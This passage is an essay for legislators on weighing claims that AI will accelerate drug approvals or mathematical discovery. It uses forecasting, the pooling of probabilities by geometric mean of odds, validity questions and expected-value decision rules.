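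A market in 2035 approvals would have the problems of long-dated bets, so near-term questions are better. Roche, for example, has asked Good Judgment Open's forecasters about filings to start human trials. On Metaculus, unpaid forecasters have already predicted the 2035 count in Matthew Barnett's question *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020). Their median is 69, with a 25% chance of fewer than 42 and a 25% chance of more than 116. A smooth curve through those three numbers puts the chance of 94 or more at about 35%, but that is for a single year, and a three-year average of 94 would be harder to reach. Only 19 people have made forecasts. When there were 18, the median was 58, and the same calculation gives 28%.

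### Pooling the answers

A legislator now has several probabilities and needs one. A good way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds, which the Good Judgment Project used before its final adjustment. To give some sources more weight than others, raise each source's odds to its weight before multiplying:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … (weights add up to 1)

Unlike a plain average of probabilities, this method gives the same answer whether you update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a new trial result triples every source's odds, it triples the pooled odds too. But a single source at 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, so it is wise to keep the inputs between, say, 1% and 99%.

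These figures for the rewritten drug question are illustrative:

| Source | Probability | Odds | Equal weights | Last two share evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate and trial arithmetic | 5% | 0.053 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Forecasters with good records | 8% | 0.087 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Panel of AI specialists | 20% | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Small online crowd | 30% | 0.43 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Pooled probability | | | 13% | 10% |

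In the last column, the panel and the crowd relied on the same Phase 1 figures, so together they count as one source. The answer drops from 13% to 10%.

The error is much larger for someone who treats every report as new evidence. Deloitte's *The convergence of AI technologies and human expertise in pharma R&D* takes its Phase 1 figure from the same 24 molecules. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* repeats a financial data company's figures of 80 to 90% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2, which match the same count so closely that they probably come from it. Suppose, generously, that the result triples the odds of a doubling. A reader who starts at 5% should then move to 14%, but one who triples the odds for each of the three reports ends up at 59%.

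### When a computer can check the answer

The claim that AI will prove at least half of the conjectures on a published list of 50 by the end of 2027 is easier to make checkable. Mathematicians outside the company can write each conjecture in Lean, freeze the list, and use the software to check the proofs.

The rate at which people used to solve such problems is a poor guide once thousands of agents can attempt them, so it should count for much less here than the trial record does in drug research. A small blind test should count for much more, and a ministry could pay for one like First Proof, using conjectures drawn at random from the list. A market would also work well, since the bets pay out within about a year and there is little room to dispute the outcome.

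Suppose the estimates for a claim are 5% from the base rate, 20% from an expert panel, 50% from a market and 75% from someone who has seen the blind test. Averaging their log odds with equal weights gives 31%, while weights of 5%, 15%, 25% and 55% respectively give 56%. Nobody can derive those weights exactly, but for the drug claim it would be hard to justify giving a quick test more than half the weight, because no quick test comes close to measuring approvals.

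Most claims fall between these two. For example, it is quick to check whether code passes tests, but slow to check whether it will still be easy to maintain in five years.

### Questions to put to any claimant

A non-expert can learn a good deal by asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, suggests starting with these questions and applies them to GPQA, a set of 448 science questions so hard that experts with PhDs get only 65% right. A high score mostly supports the claim that an AI system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It doesn't support the claim that the system can reason like a graduate in general, because the test covers only three sciences and provides answers to choose from.

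The same check works on the claim "AI designs better drugs". Most of the evidence comes from Phase 1, which doesn't test whether the drugs work, a gap in what the guide calls content validity. The guide uses external validity to mean whether a result holds in other settings. Roland's AI programmes all came from small companies, while success rates across the industry did not change. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted standard, which for drugs is approval. By July 2026 no AI-discovered drug had been approved, according to Axios.

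The guide can mislead people who read it as a verdict on AI's abilities, because a weak test leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't make it false. The guide rightly warned in September 2025 that solving olympiad problems does not show expert-level mathematical reasoning. A year later, AI was solving Millennium problems.

For an acceleration claim, the guide's approach leads to more specific questions:

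- Compared with what? A Phase 1 success rate of 75% looks excellent beside today's 47%. But Norstella reports that the whole industry passed more than 75% of its drugs in 2006 to 2008.
- Could the system or its developers have known the answers? If they could, ask for a blind test, or for predictions about results that will come out next month.
- How many attempts were there? If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, 20 teams trying it have a 64% chance of producing at least one success to announce.
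- Who checked it, and could they see the data? CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from a European think tank, cited the "44% more materials" study that MIT disowned. It plotted the result in a chart beside studies of doctors and consultants. The primer had footnotes throughout, but a footnote to an unchecked study adds no check.
- What should we see by 2028 if you are right? Someone who expects approvals to double by 2035 should expect a surge of drugs entering trials, or much shorter trials, well before then. If the claimant expects neither, it is hard to see where the extra drugs would come from.

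### Spending money before anyone knows

If a legislator gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, the right decision depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that hiring and training extra FDA reviewers costs $50 million, and would prevent $1 billion of losses from delayed drugs if applications double. Hiring them is worth it if the chance of a doubling is above 5%. Now suppose someone proposes closing a network of trial hospitals because AI will soon make it unnecessary. Closing it would save $50 million, but would cost $1 billion if they are wrong, so it makes sense only if the claim is at least 95% likely to be true. A 10% chance therefore justifies hiring the reviewers but not closing the hospitals.

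Funders can pay for larger programmes in stages and fix the conditions for each payment in advance. If the second payment depended on AI drugs doing better in Phase 2, the condition would be hard to test. Distinguishing reliably between a 40% and a 28% success rate would take about 240 AI drug programmes and 240 others, and only 117 AI-enabled treatments had entered trials at all by mid-2026. A condition based on how fast trials recruit patients could be tested much sooner, because each trial enrols many people.

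Paying for a test first can be better than either funding or refusing the whole programme. Suppose a $500 million programme would be worth $2 billion if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the claim has a 10% chance of being true, the programme's expected value is $200 million, so the legislator should refuse. But suppose a test comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result raises the chance to 31% and the expected value to about $615 million, which justifies funding. The option to fund only after a positive result is worth about $30 million, so the test is worth buying if it costs less than that.

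A critic can fairly object that these estimates are falsely precise. Someone made up the 5%, the 20% and the weights, and multiplying them makes the result look more authoritative than the word "unlikely" would. Officials will quote the pooled figure and forget the assumptions. Worse, the same procedure in 2025 would have given a low probability to AI solving a Millennium problem within a year, and the arithmetic might have made people more confident in that mistake.

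The last point is right. Pooling offers no protection when every source shares a blind spot, which is a reason to repeat the exercise every year and to prefer decisions that a ministry can reverse. The rest of the objection applies at least as much to forecasts made in words. An official who calls a doubling "unlikely" and declines to hire reviewers has also assumed a probability, but nobody can see it, challenge it or score it later. The figure doesn't have to be exact. The four sources in the drug example range from 5% to 30%, and hiring the reviewers at least breaks even throughout that range. Other decisions depend on where in the range the figure falls. If a programme is worth funding only above 12%, then the difference between 13% and 10% rests on a judgement about who read the same report, and the legislator should pay for a test instead of another round of forecasts.
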